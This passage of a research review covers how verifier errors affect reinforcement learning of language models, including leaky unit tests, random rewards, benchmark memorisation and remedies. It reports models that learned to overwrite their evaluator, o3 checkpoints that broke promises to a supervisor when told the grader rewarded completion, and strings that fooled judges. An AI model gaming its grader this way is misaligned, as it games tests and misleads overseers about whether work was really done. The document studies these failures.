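*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also measured how training on a test suite with natural gaps affects accuracy on new problems. Five pairs of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. The runs in each pair differed only in their tests. One used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 105 extra tests from a project that extends the benchmark.

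The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but the policies trained with the extra tests were only 0.20 points more accurate on 292 other exercises. The upper bound on this accuracy gap was 0.75 points at 95% confidence, below the 1.5-point limit the study had set in advance for calling the harm negligible. The upper bound was also below the limit in two other model families.

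This is good evidence that the faulty tests didn't cause a collapse, but weaker evidence that they did no harm. Accuracy rose by only about two points with either set of tests, and the experiment can't exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of that gain.

Although the policy was rewarded for real bugs, it didn't learn to write them more often. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and in the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise doesn't help on the next. This fits the finding from planted errors that a false positive spreads more easily when many problems share it. The largest model here had 1.5 billion parameters, so the result might change with larger models or longer training.

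Faulty tests become much more dangerous when the policy can edit them, because one editing trick works on every problem, while an accidental bug helps only on the problem it affects. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers first fine-tuned six models on examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. In another experiment, Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the programming problems.

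### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards unrelated to its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with true rewards. This result made it harder to tell whether a verifier was helping at all.

The theory of random errors predicts no such gain, because random rewards have a Youden index of zero. Gupta and Joshi add that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

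*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Random updates may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

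Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the MATH-500 benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains, and random rewards made training unstable.

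Some of the improvement may not have been learning. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered the untrained Qwen models' scores, and that much of the apparent gain from training restored the accuracy the models already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism after comparing the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official or standardised results.

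Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both clipping and memorisation as full explanations for the gains from random rewards. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything useful, though it makes the model more confident. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have few wrong answers to reinforce. This explains why random rewards would do little harm better than it explains why they would produce a large improvement.

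None of the three explanations fully accounts for the newest experiment. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems to train two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from after a little more training on higher-quality data. Both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. With responses written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With responses written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. The difference between the two versions' gains can't come from which responses happened to earn a reward, so it must come from the models themselves.

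The prompt mattered too. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, training with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. They conclude that training can bring out an ability the model already has if the prompt calls for it.

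These gains are unreliable. When the later OLMo-2 version trained on the earlier one's responses, the best of 16 runs reached 80.0%, but the average run gained only 4.5 points. Someone without correct answers to check against would not know which run to keep. This variation between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw instability and no dependable gain on their own synthetic problems.

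Researchers still dispute the cause, but a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen model is not enough to establish that the reward was informative. Studies of verifiers also need a run with random rewards, and tests on a different model family and on problems written after the model's training data was collected.

### Behaviour that follows the grader

In all these experiments, researchers detected exploitation by comparing the verifier's reward with a better measure of correctness. When the grader rewards correct work, that comparison can't distinguish a policy that tries to solve the task from one that tries to get a high reward from its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that can.

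Researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A large difference between the copies' behaviour means that the model's behaviour depends on what the grader is said to reward.

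The models were checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. At a late checkpoint, the copy that was told the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A broader test used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's preferences and those of users or developers, the models increasingly followed the grader as training went on. The results changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, so later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to the documents in general.

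Training on flawed rewards may strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's stated preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the unmodified model.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, the trend varied between tasks, and the released o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. The experiment also didn't vary the verifier's error rate, so it doesn't establish that verifier errors caused the trend. But it points to a risk that measuring error rates would miss. A policy could earn its rewards without exploiting the verifier throughout training and still exploit a different grader later, once it has information about what that grader accepts.

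### The structure of an error and its rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a verifier's errors matters more than how often they occur. They distinguish three cases. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

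The experiments above fit this well. Training with the hybrid that used the fine-tuned verifier collapsed, even though 98.3% of the answers it accepted on fixed data were correct. The original MBPP tests accepted far more wrong programs, yet training with them did almost no measurable harm.

The survey's third case also includes wrong reference answers. In one study, researchers replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model tended to give. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The loss grew with the error rate, so the rate still matters when the errors are of the same kind.

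Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Usually nobody knows whether the policy can do this until training has failed, so the distinction is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Model families differ in how well they tolerate random errors and how readily they exploit a verifier. Both models that learned to cheat from the fine-tuning examples were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B was resistant. Benchmark memorisation also casts doubt on any result that combines Qwen2.5-Math with MATH-500 or AIME 2024.

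Few of the trained policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. The survey found no training studies of verifiers for agents that use tools on long tasks. Its conclusion about structure is therefore well supported for small models on maths and code, but largely untested elsewhere.

### Remedies and the errors they address

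A remedy that works against one kind of error may do nothing about another. Gradient correction, for example, addresses random errors. If a verifier accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the developer can replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − f) / (τ − f)

With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an accepted sample gets a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one gets −0.125. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. GRPO would cancel this change when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the methods Gupta and Joshi describe apply their corrections after that step.

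The correction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. If a policy finds a phrase that the verifier always accepts, each sample with that phrase receives a reward of 1.125, and the correction does not discourage it. No study in the survey tested gradient correction against this kind of error. When wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, one version of the correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

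A related method needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending about a tenth of the rule checker's rejections to a small model. The method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when researchers deliberately added rejections that depended on answer format. With the errors of real verifiers, it raised accuracy by only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Stronger verifiers also mainly address false rejections. Examples include the hybrid that Huang and colleagues built and TinyV, which adds a small model to the rule checker. TinyV gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. These gains are modest, and Gupta and Joshi note that studies rarely report how often the added model accepts wrong answers, a weakness a policy could exploit.

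Developers can train a judge to reject known exploits. In one experiment from the survey, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The result comes from one policy and one judge.

Weak unit-test suites are easy to find. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which exercises would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would remove about half of these false positives, though some repairs would be to the extra tests. The repairs would make the training reward more trustworthy, but in this experiment better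 tests barely improved the policy.

Most of the remedies tested against exploitation bring back a trusted check, but how much checking they need varies. Exact checks on one step in ten were enough to relieve most of the plateaus caused by planted errors. But in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, where the errors were natural, adding a verifiable reward on 10% of the data did not prevent or reliably delay exploitation of the process reward model trained with step labels.

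VeriGate relies much more heavily on its answer checker, which decides every group that contains both right and wrong answers. Adding this rule to the failed 1.5-billion-parameter run, while still using the product of the step scores for all other groups, brought GSM8K accuracy from 31.16% back to 71.00%. The rule needs an answer checker, so it can't help with proofs, essays or other tasks where developers most need a learned reward.

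Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. No remedy in the survey has handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together.
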